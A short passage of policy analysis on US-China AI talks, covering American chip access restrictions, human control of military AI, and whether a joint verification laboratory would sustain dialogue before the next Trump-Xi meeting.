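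The new American restrictions on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent saw no contradiction between competing on AI and agreeing that humans should control its military use. But analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the chip restrictions were among several things that could test the improvement in relations. An exchange of researchers would be vulnerable to the same disputes and would also need American chips.

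The two governments opened their AI talks without a shared laboratory, so they evidently did not need one to start talking. If they founded one now, it would follow a political thaw, as many scientific agreements have, and it would be hard to credit the laboratory with any later improvement in relations. A laboratory could still help keep the talks going. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular work on verification would give technical staff a reason to stay in touch between summits, if officials listened to them. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December, when tariffs will probably take up much of their time.
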